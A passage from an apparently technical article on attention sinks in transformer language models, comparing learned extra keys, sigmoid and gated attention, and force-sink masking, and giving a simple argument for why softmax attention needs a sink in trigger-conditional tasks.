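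| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

Sun and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 variants did not settle whether the extra value had to be learned. In these Llama-style models, a learned key with a value of zero removes both the sink on the first token and the massive activations, so the heads need an extra key that attracts attention but not a learned value.

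Fewer heads use the extra key as a sink when its value is large. Gu and colleagues fixed the extra value to a vector with a single nonzero coordinate and increased its length. At length 1, 70% of heads had a sink on the extra key. At length 20, fewer than 2% did, and 26% had a sink on the first token instead. A longer value adds more to the residual stream, so this result supports the idea that heads attend to a sink in order to add little.

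Attention weights that sum to one appear to be the underlying reason. When Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in attention with a sigmoid and removed the normalisation, fewer than 1% of heads had a sink, and the loss fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they used the same sigmoid but normalised the weights to sum to one, the share was 30%. In models with a billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced it from 45% to about 2%, with a slightly higher loss of 3.10 compared with 3.07. (Unnormalised weights have no fixed total, so these measurements rescale them afterwards.)

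Gated attention, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Qiu and colleagues applied to large language models in 2025, keeps the softmax but lets the model reduce a head's output directly:

```
output_i = gate(x_i) * Σ_j α_ij v_j
```

The gate is a learned function of the attending token's vector. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters with and without gates, and gave the ungated model a larger MLP to make the parameter counts similar. After 20 billion tokens, 0.5% of heads in the gated model had a sink, compared with 54% in the ungated model. After 100 billion, the shares were about 2% and 86%.

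After the shorter training, the gated model scored clearly higher on benchmarks, averaging 54.55 compared with 52.26. After the longer training, the averages were nearly equal, at 61.56 and 61.58. A transformer with almost no sinks can therefore perform as well as one with sinks in most of its heads.

A transformer can also keep the sink without the massive activations. The modified GPT-2 mentioned earlier does this by replacing the residual vector at position 1 with a learned vector after every MLP, which adds 12 × 768 = 9,216 parameters at GPT-2 small's dimensions.

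In this version, the replacement overwrites whatever the MLP produces at position 1, so p_1 doesn't need to become a distinctive vector. The sink still forms, which is further evidence that it doesn't require GPT-2's usual route from p_1 through the first MLP. The modified model reached a loss below 3 within 14 billion tokens, but this doesn't show that the change improves training, because the ordinary GPT-2 runs used for comparison failed after about 8 billion tokens, possibly due to an error in the setup.

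Peng and colleagues achieved something similar without extra parameters by using force-sink masking, which restricts the vector at position 1 to 16 coordinates of the residual stream and the vectors at all other positions to the rest. This separates the first position from the others at every layer, so the model doesn't have to learn to recognise it. After 20 billion tokens, about 71% of heads had a sink, more than in the ordinary model, and the vectors at position 1 were much shorter.

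They argue from these experiments that forming a sink early helps a model learn, but their results are less consistent than that. They trained the ordinary model at three learning rates, and the run with the fewest sinks had the best average score:

| Learning rate | Heads with a sink | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 54% | 52.26 |
| 0.0004 | 68% | 53.38 |
| 0.0005 | 33% | 54.03 |

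Force-sink masking improved the average at all three rates. But after 100 billion tokens, its scores were only slightly above or below the ordinary model's. The benefit may therefore come from separating the coordinates or from faster early learning, and not from the sink itself.

### Tasks that require a sink

The models with gates or sigmoid attention show that a sink isn't necessary in every transformer, but it could still be necessary in those with ordinary softmax attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a proof that it is for certain computations, which Yuval Ran-Milo published in 2026 as *Attention sinks are provably necessary in softmax transformers*. According to its title, the paper concerns trigger-conditional tasks, in which the required output depends on whether a trigger has appeared.

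A simplified example shows how softmax can force a sink in such a task. Suppose that a head must add almost nothing until the trigger appears. Suppose also that one token has a value vector of zero, while all other value vectors have a component of at least a in some direction. If the head gives the zero-value token a weight of w, its output in that direction is at least

```
(1 - w) a
```

To keep this below a small limit ε, the head needs

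```
w ≥ 1 - ε/a
```

If a is 1 and ε is 0.05, at least 95% of the attention must go to the zero-value token.

If any one of this example's assumptions were dropped, the model might not need a sink. If the ordinary value vectors could point in opposite directions, their average might be close to zero without one. With unnormalised sigmoid attention, all the weights could be close to zero at once, and with a gate, the model could suppress the output after the softmax. A later block could also cancel an unwanted output, unless the task or the architecture rules this out.

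The zero-value token in the example could also be at any position, provided that all later tokens can attend to it and the model can identify it. Every text has a first token that all later tokens can attend to, so the first position is a natural choice for a causal language model. GPT-2 identifies the first token by p_1, Mistral apparently by BOS, and the Llama models by both BOS and the effect of the causal mask.
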